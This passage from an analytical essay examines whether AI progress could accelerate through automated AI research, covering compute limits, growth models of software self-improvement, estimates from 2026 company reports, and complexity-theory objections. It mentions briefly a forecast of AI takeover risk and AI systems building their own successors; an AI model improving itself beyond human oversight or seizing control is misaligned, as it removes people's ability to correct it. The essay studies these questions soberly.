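Dettmers's forecast that rack improvements would reach their limit in 2026 or 2027 is still unresolved. Nvidia's Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs, the same number as its predecessor, but data moves between them twice as fast. The IEA expects the power density of AI servers to increase fourfold between 2025 and 2027, after an elevenfold rise in the previous five years. By then a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Engineers can't keep increasing power density at that rate for long, so rack improvements are quite likely to slow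 before 2030, even if Dettmers's forecast turns out to be a few years early.

### Forecasts for 2030 and a slowdown afterwards

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI forecast that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with power as the tightest constraint. Epoch assumed that training compute would grow about fourfold a year. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was roughly on that path. A year later, the path had reached about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Grok 4 was still the largest known run. Companies now seldom publish these figures, so larger runs may well exist. To reach the forecast by the end of 2030, the compute used in the largest run has to grow about threefold a year from Grok 4's level.

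Forecasts of AI's power needs have risen since then. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* describes a 2025 forecast by Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI that a leading training run could need more than 4 gigawatts by 2030, and that American AI capacity could pass 50 gigawatts. Ostrovsky's figures from July 2026 are 10 gigawatts for the training run and 100 gigawatts for American capacity. These figures extend trends, so they rise during a boom and would fall in a slump.

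Few of the present growth rates can last far beyond 2030. By then the leading companies may already have most of the world's AI chips, their training runs can't get much longer, and spending can't keep growing by 68% a year. If spending levelled off and chips kept improving at their recent rate, compute would grow by 49% a year instead of fivefold. A hundredfold increase would then take 11.5 years instead of just under 3. Forecasts for 2028 would hardly change, but a forecaster who expected some ability to arrive in 2033, after another hundredfold increase in training compute, would have to move the date to about 2042.

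How much this would slow AI depends on software. Epoch AI's index of AI ability has been rising by 14 points a year, while effective compute has grown by about 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, 0.7 from raw compute and 1.0 from software. If the index keeps rising in proportion to those orders of magnitude, it would still gain about 10 points a year with raw compute growing by only 0.17 orders a year and software improving as before. If software gains have really been only twofold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, and continue at that rate, the index would gain fewer than 7 points a year. It could gain even less if researchers need ever more compute to discover better software.

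## Whether better software can outrun hardware: the takeoff debate

Slower progress in chips would matter less if AI took over the search for better software. A better program gets more out of existing chips, and a company can install it without building a factory or waiting for a grid connection. Each improvement would also give the company more or better AI researchers to find the next one. Most people who now expect a fast takeoff have this loop in mind, and they call the extreme case a software intelligence explosion.

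### From Good to Hanson

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity". In 1993 he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the 2030 date hasn't passed.

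*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, defined recursive self-improvement as improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, and not only its performance at a task. A program that gets better at writing AI programs might improve itself in this way, while a chess program that learns better openings wins more games but gets no better at programming.

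In 2008 Yudkowsky debated takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson on their shared blog. Yudkowsky thought one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks or even hours. He argued that self-improvement should either stall or accelerate rapidly, because anything in between needs returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. Hanson replied that progress comes from many small innovations, which rivals copy and trade, so growth would speed up across the economy rather than within a single project. He thought the whole economy might start doubling every few weeks or months.

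So far, Hanson looks closer to the truth on whether one project would pull ahead. Epoch AI found Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models roughly level in November 2026. Whether the loop slows to a stop or keeps accelerating is still open.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

Let S be the level of software, measured by how much a given amount of computing achieves, and let C be the compute available, which stays fixed. If AI does all the research, the number of automated researchers is proportional to C × S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them. The standard model, which economists first used for growth in the whole economy, then gives

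growth rate of S = k × (C × S)ᵃ × S⁻ᵇ = k × Cᵃ × Sᵃ⁻ᵇ

Here k sets the initial pace. The number a measures the returns to research effort, so doubling the researchers multiplies the pace by 2ᵃ. The number b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so doubling S divides the pace by 2ᵇ. Each doubling of S takes less time than the last if a is larger than b, and more time if b is larger.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through a case with a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. They start from a recent estimate that better software halves the compute needed for training every 4.5 months. Each later doubling of S takes 76% as long as the one before. The table compares this with an invented case in which ideas get harder to find slightly too fast for doublings to speed up.

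| | a = 1.40, b = 1.01 | a = 0.80, b = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 7.8 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 13.6 months |
| Total for all nine | 17 months | 75 months |

Nine doublings improve the software 512-fold. By then, progress in the first case is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and the formula goes to infinity two months later. Real software has a ceiling, so modellers make the returns shrink as S approaches it.

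Dettmers's claim that linear progress needs exponential resources is true in both columns. In the first column, keeping the original pace requires 2^(b/a), or 1.65, times as many researchers for each doubling of S as for the one before. After nine doublings, the work requires 90 times as many researchers, but the chips can run 512 times as many, so progress accelerates. In the second column, each doubling requires 2.4 times as many researchers and supplies only twice as many, so progress slows. Progress can therefore accelerate even though each doubling requires more researchers than the last, as long as the supply of researchers grows faster than the number required.

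The model also weakens Yudkowsky's point about the middle ground. If a exceeded b by only 0.05, each doubling would take 97% as long as the last. A thousandfold improvement would take 39 months, compared with 45 at a constant pace. Progress would look steady for years before the loop ran away.

Even the ratio of a to b doesn't determine how quickly progress would speed up. A value of 1.40 for a means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is odd, because researchers working in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work. Halving both a and b leaves the ratio unchanged, but increases the time progress takes to become ten times as fast from 17 months to about 32.

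### The jump at the start

The table assumes progress begins at today's pace. Handing research to AI could raise that pace at once by adding far more researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. AI agents use roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task lasting up to eight hours, so those chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

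Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from a more modest scenario, in which AI replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally good ones who think 30 times as fast. This provides 900 times as much thinking, but their median guess is that software would improve only 8 times as fast, because experiments would still take time and chips.

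With an eightfold jump, the nine doublings in the fading case would take about 9 months instead of 75, which is quicker than in the accelerating case without a jump. Progress would keep slowing and return to today's pace after a little over two years and 15 doublings, a 33,000-fold improvement. At today's pace, those doublings would take more than five and a half years. For the first year or two, the size of the jump may matter more than whether a exceeds b, which much of the debate is about.

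Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. These forecasts begin when AI can do all the research, and they assume that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. Davidson and Houlden also write that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". They conclude more generally that progress over a year could easily be three times as fast and possibly ten times, but not thirty times unless AI finds a radically new approach.

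### Estimates of a/b

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated a/b for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). They compared growth in published papers, a stand-in for research effort, with growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9. The widest 90% range was 0.4 to 2.7, and only the range for language models, 1.1 to 3.2, was entirely above 1.

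Counting papers about language is a poor way to measure effort because it misses some of the research behind language models. Residual connections, for example, came from work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's spending and staff. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, while a weighted average of the company's compute and staff grew about 3.2-fold, which makes a/b about 0.96.

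They then adjusted for compute staying fixed. They estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort, so extra automated researchers can increase only the remaining third. This divides a/b by three, which puts every central estimate well below 1.

Davidson and Houlden, building on earlier work by Davidson and Daniel Eth, also made a deduction for fixed compute but estimated a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. One reason is that they then adjusted the estimate upward to account for automated researchers getting smarter as well as more numerous. Nobody has measured how large that effect is. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a model from 2019, would achieve very little, so increasing the number of researchers can't be enough on its own.

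*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software. Greater efficiency yields more AI work from the same compute, and greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Capability matters more when a project needs every task done. If people still had to do a tenth of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research could go at most ten times as fast, however many copies of the AI a company ran.

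All these estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly, so they may overstate how much software can improve on its own. Some improvements, like the transformer, help far more on large computers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) offer a hopeful explanation: researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they had large computers. With fixed hardware they might look for different methods, but there is little evidence about how well that would work.

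### How much better software could get

Acceleration can't last long if software is already near its ceiling. In February 2025, Davidson and colleagues estimated that better software could still raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude. They assumed OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ FLOP, five orders of magnitude more than their estimate of the compute a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime. If each of GPT-6's calculations were as useful as a brain's, software would have to improve by five orders of magnitude just to learn as efficiently as a person.

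They added another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improving on human learning. Humans spend little of their lives studying, much of what they study is poorly chosen, and evolution did not select for the best possible learning method. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

The training compute assumed for GPT-6 was probably too high. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the trend in training compute implied only about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Using that figure reduces the gap to human learning from 5 orders of magnitude to 3.3, which lowers the range to about 7 to 15 orders and the midpoint to 11. Davidson and Houlden's later estimate, which assumes 10²⁸ FLOP for the first AI that can take over research, is 6 to 16 orders, with the same midpoint.

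This correction is small compared with the other uncertainties. The figure for a human lifetime assumes that the brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 30 years, and Carlsmith's range for the brain extends a hundredfold in each direction. The estimate of 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for surpassing human learning is mostly guesswork. But even 6 orders of magnitude would be a millionfold improvement, or about six years of gains at Epoch AI's best guess for the present rate. If Dettmers is right that the transformer is close to optimal, the room for improvement must be much smaller than that. His view is hard to reconcile with how little text a child needs to learn a language.

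### Whether research would run out of chips

The strongest objection to a software explosion is that research needs experiments, which need chips. A million brilliant automated researchers could propose a million ideas a day, but they would have to test them on the computers their company already has.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states the objection using a formula that economists apply to factories:

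Y = (½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p)

Y is the pace of progress, K is compute, L is thinking, and p measures how easily compute and thinking can replace each other. K and L both start at 1. If p is negative and K stays at 1, Lᵖ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and Y cannot exceed 2^(−1/p). One estimate of p for American manufacturing is about −0.4, which would cap AI research at roughly six times its present pace. Estimates for other parts of the economy give ceilings between about 2 and 100 times the present pace.

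Forethought thinks these estimates are weak evidence about AI. They come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change the ratio of thinking to compute by many orders of magnitude. They also leave out the effect of making workers smarter, because they only cover adding more of them. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher.

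Better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If a program needs half the computation, they can test twice as many ideas. A critic can reply that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that a company with a fixed supply of chips can never run more of those. Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of such experiments has fallen for ten years without slowing software progress.

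This is a good answer to the claim that such experiments already limit progress, but a weaker one to the formula, because the number of researchers rose during the same years and may have made up for the missing experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the bottleneck directly by looking at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024. If a company buys much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the two are probably substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Thinking can largely stand in for compute if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, fixed compute eventually stops progress from accelerating unless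 ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Their first calculation gave 2.58, meaning that a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages went with about 2.6% more compute per employee. Their second counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Each experiment became more expensive relative to wages because the largest models grew so fast, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't do without the experiments. This calculation gave −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

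The data don't show which of the two is right. There were only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research used a third as much compute as training at every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the assumed ratio wouldn't affect the results, but a change in the true ratio over the decade could.

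Forethought puts the chance of software improving by five orders of magnitude in under a year, without more hardware, at 10% to 40%. That seems reasonable, if only because the evidence is too thin to justify anything near 0% or 100%. The hardware bottleneck also matters less for finding cheap solutions than for an intelligence explosion. If AI could speed up software progress at most sixfold, there would be no explosion, but a year at that pace would still bring six years' worth of progress.

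### Thorstad and Chollet

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis's supporters make an extraordinary claim about growth on too little evidence. One assumption he disputes, which the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out in 2010, is that a more intelligent machine will be proportionately better at designing intelligent machines. Thorstad replies that ideas get harder to find, that one slow part of a process can hold up the rest, and that computing has physical limits. He adds that in fields such as chess, exponential growth in computing has brought only steady gains in performance.

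Thorstad is right that Good's "unquestionably" doesn't follow. The first two objections correspond to b and to the shortage of experiments, so they could well stop the loop, but the estimates above don't show that they will. The physical limits are too distant to stop software from improving this decade. As for chess, the loop needs each gain in ability to raise research output by enough, which people can try to measure. Ability doesn't have to grow exponentially on any particular scale.

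Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence is most persuasive against the full hypothesis, in which machines quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Davidson and Houlden's forecast of three years of progress in one year needs much less evidence.

AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence is always specialised for some kind of problem and depends on its surroundings. A person's abilities come not only from their brain but also from language, tools, books and other people. He noted that no single human has designed a mind greater than their own, and that people with very high IQs seldom change the world. He also argued that science already improves itself, since discoveries produce better instruments and methods, yet it advances at a steady pace while using exponentially more researchers.

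The point about surroundings is a good reason to doubt that a lone program could become superintelligent by rewriting itself. But AI companies run agents that use the same books and software as people do and can share results with thousands of copies. As the growth model makes clear, the comparison with science also leaves out how quickly progress can add researchers. A discovery in physics doesn't produce more physicists, who take about 25 years to raise and train. If better software immediately produces more automated researchers, the feedback loop could be strong enough in AI even though it was too weak in science.

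Chollet's argument is stronger outside software. An automated researcher can learn within minutes whether a program runs faster, but learning whether a drug works requires testing it on patients. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow ability, which helps improve AI, from broad ability, which helps the rest of the economy. Progress in narrow ability could accelerate for some time while progress in broad ability continued at nearly the same rate.

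### What AI companies reported in 2026

AI now does much of the work at the companies that build it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Engineers were each adopting eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

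None of these figures measures speed. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and not their quality. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. But in March, the median estimate among 130 members of Anthropic's research teams was that they produced four times as much as they would have without AI, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

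Some of the company's tests involved research itself:

| Test | Earlier result | Result in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | 3-fold (May 2025) | 52-fold |
| Choosing a better next step than a researcher did | 51% of cases (November 2025) | 64% of cases |
| Closing a performance gap in an AI safety problem | 23% (two people, about a week) | 97% (AI agents, 800 hours in total) |

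A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code in the first test run four times as fast, so the 52-fold result is far beyond human performance. But part of a training system can improve enormously without the whole improving much. If two stages of a process take equal time, making one 52 times as fast makes the whole process less than twice as fast. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause "growth spurts", with rapid gains wherever a computer can easily check the result, then a stall until AI can also improve the slower parts.

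The second test used only moments where the researcher had gone off course, so it doesn't show that AI has better judgement in general. In the third, people chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. People still choose what to work on. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well.

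### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues devised a test using the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of model ability. They assume that software improves in proportion to research effort, since both have roughly tripled each year, and estimate that a 1% improvement in software raises the index by about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain must raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

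Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. If Anthropic's staff now produce four times as much, each point adds about 9% to their output, which compounds to roughly fourfold over 16 points. If they produce only twice as much, each point adds about 4%. Both gains are too small for the feedback loop to sustain itself, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself.

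That conclusion is sensitive to the assumed rate of software progress. If software improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI now guesses, instead of threefold, the required gain falls from 15% to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. But tenfold software gains combined with fivefold growth in training compute should have raised the index by about 25 points a year, and it has risen by only 14 a year. If we adjust the link between software and the index to match this slower rise, the required gain goes back up to about 13%.

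The 9% is also an average over more than a year, during which AI became much more useful. Suppose the first 8 points made researchers 1.3 times as productive and the next 8 raised that to 4 times. The recent gain would then be about 15% per point, right at the threshold. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, think newer systems are probably approaching that threshold.

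### Forecasts and a dissent

Several well-informed people expect AI to cross the threshold soon. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He argued in 2018 that takeoff would probably be gradual, but a gradual takeoff can still come soon. His forecast is a judgement about danger, not a measurement of how fast AI is improving.

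The computer scientist Cal Newport disagrees with all of this. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough, and that many important inventions are still missing. He regards recursive self-improvement as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s to avoid discussing technical details.

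The age of an idea is no evidence against it, and in 2026 companies published technical details that earlier futurists didn't have. Newport's point about missing inventions is a stronger objection. Anthropic itself describes a possible future in which progress stalls because more compute and data can't produce good research judgement, which would need a new design to replace the transformer. It considers this unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off. But Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and some of its measurements rely on Claude to judge Claude's work.

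OpenAI's tests also give Newport some support. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days. If people still have to do such work, the loop will run at their speed.

### Telling a takeoff from steady progress

In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index, 5 points above the previous best, which GPT-6 Astra had set about two months earlier. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, the record would have risen 2 or 3 points in that time. But records jump when companies release new models, so one high score can't show that the trend has changed. The length of software task that AI can complete gives a clearer sign of acceleration. Anthropic says it now doubles about every four months, rather than every seven as before.

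Neither measure shows what is causing the progress. The index could rise faster because AI is improving AI, or because companies are buying more chips and hiring more people. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration that would continue even if those outside inputs stopped growing. Both are now growing fast, and staff numbers at leading companies have been rising two- or threefold a year. With inputs growing this quickly, we would therefore expect incremental progress to look like a steady gain of 14 points a year. In a takeoff, the yearly gain would keep rising even when spending and hiring didn't speed up.

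A takeoff would require the pace of software improvement to keep rising for several generations of models. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that gains over a few generations don't imply sustained acceleration, since the easiest improvements may come first. The time between generations also matters, and training runs can take three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. If a company released a model every three months, and software improved 2-fold in the first generation, 4-fold in the second, 8-fold in the third and so on, the software would be 2³⁶, or about 70 billion, times as good after two years. That is nearly all of the 11 orders of magnitude that software may have left, and it would be a takeoff even with a fixed delay between models.

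AI companies could make the test easier by publishing how quickly their software is improving and how much they spend on people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Without those figures, the best evidence may come if investment in chips levels off. The index's rise should then slow to about 10 points a year or less. If it kept rising by 14 points or more a year, better software would be making up for the missing hardware, most likely because of AI's own research.

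## How much problem-solving each increase in compute buys

Even a takeoff would yield few cheap solutions if each increase in compute solved only a few more problems. There is good reason to worry about this, because reducing a model's error, searching through more combinations and forecasting further ahead all follow a pattern in which multiplying the input by ten adds only a fixed amount to the result. How much this matters depends on what that fixed amount is worth and whether the pattern can be avoided.

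### Scaling laws and the value of lower error

Language models first learn by predicting text one token at a time. Their error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that this error fell roughly in proportion to compute to the power −0.05. Halving it would therefore multiply the compute by

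2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000

At the recent fivefold yearly growth in training compute, that would take between eight and nine years.

This makes further training look nearly hopeless, but the figure includes error that no model could remove. Nobody can be sure which word follows "My sister's name is". In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that separates out this unavoidable part:

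error = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is how many internal numbers the model has, D is how many tokens it learns from, and 1.69 is the unavoidable error. With 20 tokens for every internal number, the formula gives:

| Training compute | Total error | Avoidable error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²² FLOP | 2.05 | 0.36 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (about Grok 4's level) | 1.78 | 0.09 |

The total falls by only 13%, but the avoidable part falls by 75%. Halving the avoidable part takes about 100 times the compute, not a million times. The second row goes far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, so it is only a rough guide.

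A small fall in average error can also accompany a large gain in ability, because most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose one token in 100 takes understanding to predict, such as the answer to a sum, and the model gives the correct token a 1% chance. These tokens add only 0.046 to the average error. A model that learned to get them all right would be far more useful, yet its average error would fall by less than 3%.

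Improvements also compound over a long task. If each step has a 5% chance of a fatal mistake, an AI will complete a 100-step task 0.6% of the time. At 1% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 0.1%, 90%. Halving the chance of a mistake doubles the length of task that the AI can complete half the time. If real tasks work like this, Anthropic's four-month doubling time means that the chance of a mistake at each step halves whenever effective compute grows nearly fourfold, which is much faster than expected from the scaling laws for text.

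### Practice and longer reasoning

One reason for the difference is that models no longer learn only by predicting text. They also learn by trial and reward, in which a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that this training could raise its model's score on a hard American school mathematics contest from 16% to 71%. DeepSeek later put the cost of this stage at about $200,000, less than 4% of what it had spent training the original model.

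The model also learned to reason at length before answering. When DeepSeek had it answer each question 64 times and used the most common answer, the model's score rose by 16 percentage points to 87%, but this took 64 times as much computing.

Both methods soon show the usual diminishing returns. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated from OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model that training by trial and reward needed about twice as many orders of magnitude more compute as longer reasoning did for the same gain, so 10,000 times the training would help about as much as reasoning for 100 times as long. DeepSeek's gain was cheap partly because this kind of training had previously used very little compute. By July 2025, xAI was using about as much compute for it as for text prediction to train Grok 4, so another tenfold increase would be very expensive.

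Extra compute helps much more on problems where a computer can check the answer. If an AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 9.5% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts and a 63% chance after 1,000. While the chance of success is still low, ten times the compute gives nearly ten times the chance. Without a way to recognise the right answer, the AI would have 1,000 proposals and couldn't tell which one to use.

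Mathematics suits this method because a program called Lean can check a formal proof line by line. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and other famous conjectures. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that dozens of great open problems are being solved.

### Does intelligence grow as the logarithm of compute?

Altman's rule that intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of resources fits the recent record fairly well. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

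But this is a weaker guide than it seems to how many problems AI can solve. As with chess ratings, each added point on such an index multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success on some task by ten (an invented figure). Three such increases would raise a 1% chance of success to 9%, then 50%, then 91%. The index would rise by the same amount each time, but someone who needed the task done would see the AI go from nearly useless to fairly reliable.

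Both sides can therefore accept the logarithmic relationship and still disagree about how many valuable problems are within the next few steps. If many are, a modest gain could solve many at once. Something like this happened in mathematics in the autumn of 2026, when long-open problems were solved within weeks of each other while the record on Epoch AI's index rose by 5 points. The companies may have used stronger models than the ones they had released. The first AI to reach a new level also has a backlog of previously unsolvable problems to work on, which later AIs at the same level won't have.

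### When each added element doubles the work

Computational complexity is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose a planner has to choose which of n projects to include, and the only way to find the best combination is to try every combination. There are 2ⁿ of them, so each extra project doubles the work.

Multiplying compute by 10²⁴, or 24 orders of magnitude, would exceed the combined total of the earlier estimates for chips, energy on Earth and software, which is about 22.5 orders of magnitude.

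| How the work grows | With 1,000 times the compute | With 10²⁴ times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to n | Size × 1,000 | Size × 10²⁴ |
| As n³ | Size × 10 | Size × 10⁸ |
| As 2ⁿ | Size + 10 | Size + 80 |

A planner who could handle 40 projects before could now handle 120. A search through every possible protein would gain even less, because each added amino acid multiplies the number of possible chains by 20. The same increase in compute would let it cover chains only 18 amino acids longer.

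The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam used this kind of reasoning to argue that AI would not rapidly become superintelligent. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI and statistics, quotes Naam's argument and answers it in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. As Gwern reconstructs the general case, it runs as follows:

1. Most tasks that need intelligence are hard in this sense.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
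3. So the best AI will solve only slightly larger ones than people can.
4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

Naam gave an example in which the work of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. If a team at level 1 can build an AI at level 2, the next AIs under this rule are at levels 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, approaching 4. Progress does fade, as Naam argued, but he wrote that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. That figure is too low, because the AI could at least repeat the team's work. The example also holds the time and compute for each design fixed, as Gwern points out, and more compute would raise the ceiling.

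### Ways around a hard problem

The first premise is the weakest. A proof that a problem is hard usually concerns finding the exact best answer to every possible version of it, which people with a practical problem seldom need.

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With thirty cities, there are more than 10³⁰ possible routes. Yet Gwern reports that people have found the shortest route for a case with 85,900 cities, by ruling out bad routes without checking each one. For a world map of 1.9 million cities, they had found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible length by 2007. Closing that gap could take an enormous amount of computing and would save a delivery company almost nothing.

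Special structure can also make a problem easier to solve. Any method that sorts a list of n items only by comparing them needs on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case, but a program can sort whole numbers within a known range faster by counting how often each one appears. Naam's own example of a hard problem was protein folding. AlphaFold avoided the general problem by learning patterns shared by the proteins that evolution has produced, which are a tiny and unusual part of all possible amino-acid chains.

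Sometimes the best approach is to change the problem. If a warehouse robot can't recognise its surroundings as well as a person, it can follow lines painted on the floor instead. The same applies to many of the solutions people hope for. Someone designing a battery needs a material that is better and cheaper than what is on sale, not the best one possible.

*10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do. Designers of secret codes deliberately choose hard versions of problems, and a nearly correct key is useless, so neither approximation nor a lucky pattern is likely to help an attacker. As one comment on the essay suggests, there are probably codes that even a superintelligence couldn't break. Medicines and power grids, by contrast, aren't designed to be hard to understand.

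Most claims that a problem has no fast method are also unproved. Researchers believe many of them because nobody has found such a method, which is the same kind of evidence as a failed search for a cheap solution. Aaronson expects AI to discover algorithms that break codes now in use.

AI is also supplying proofs that some problems are hard. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, which concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the proofs show the work needed to compute the permanent by addition and multiplication grows faster than any fixed power of the table's width. Such proofs can still leave plenty of room for a better method. For a table 1,000 wide, the best known methods take around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or 10³⁰¹, while the minimum Anthropic proved would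 be about 500,000 if the unspecified constant in its formula were 1.

### Matrix multiplication, a faster method and a floor

In one case from 2026, AI found a better method and proved that no further improvement of the same kind is possible. A matrix is a table of numbers, and AI chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices. The method taught in school takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A larger matrix can be split into four blocks, and the same trick works on the blocks, then on the blocks within them, and so on. Each doubling of n therefore multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, so the work grows as n^2.81.

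Mathematicians spent more than fifty years reducing that exponent. It can't go below 2, because any method has to produce n² answers, and many researchers expected that 2 was achievable. Recent progress had been tiny. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives the last two records as 2.371339 and 2.371177.

OpenAI's AI then reduced the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25, in early October, a reduction about 700 times as large as the previous one. Its proof showed that a method with this exponent exists but didn't provide one. Rafael Pass, a computer scientist, constructed one by the end of the month.

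Pass's construction treats rows of numbers as polynomials, expressions such as 3 + 2z + 5z². It packs several polynomial multiplications into fewer. When the results are added with suitable shifts, most of them cancel, leaving two answers at opposite ends with a gap between them. A third answer fits into the gap. In this way c multiplications do the work of c + 2, at the cost of making the polynomials slightly longer. Repeating the trick gives exponents as close as one likes to

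(3/2) × ln(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / ln(1 + 2/c)

The formula gives 2.367 with c = 10, which is better than the old record, and 2.261 with c = 100. When c is very large, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so the formula approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

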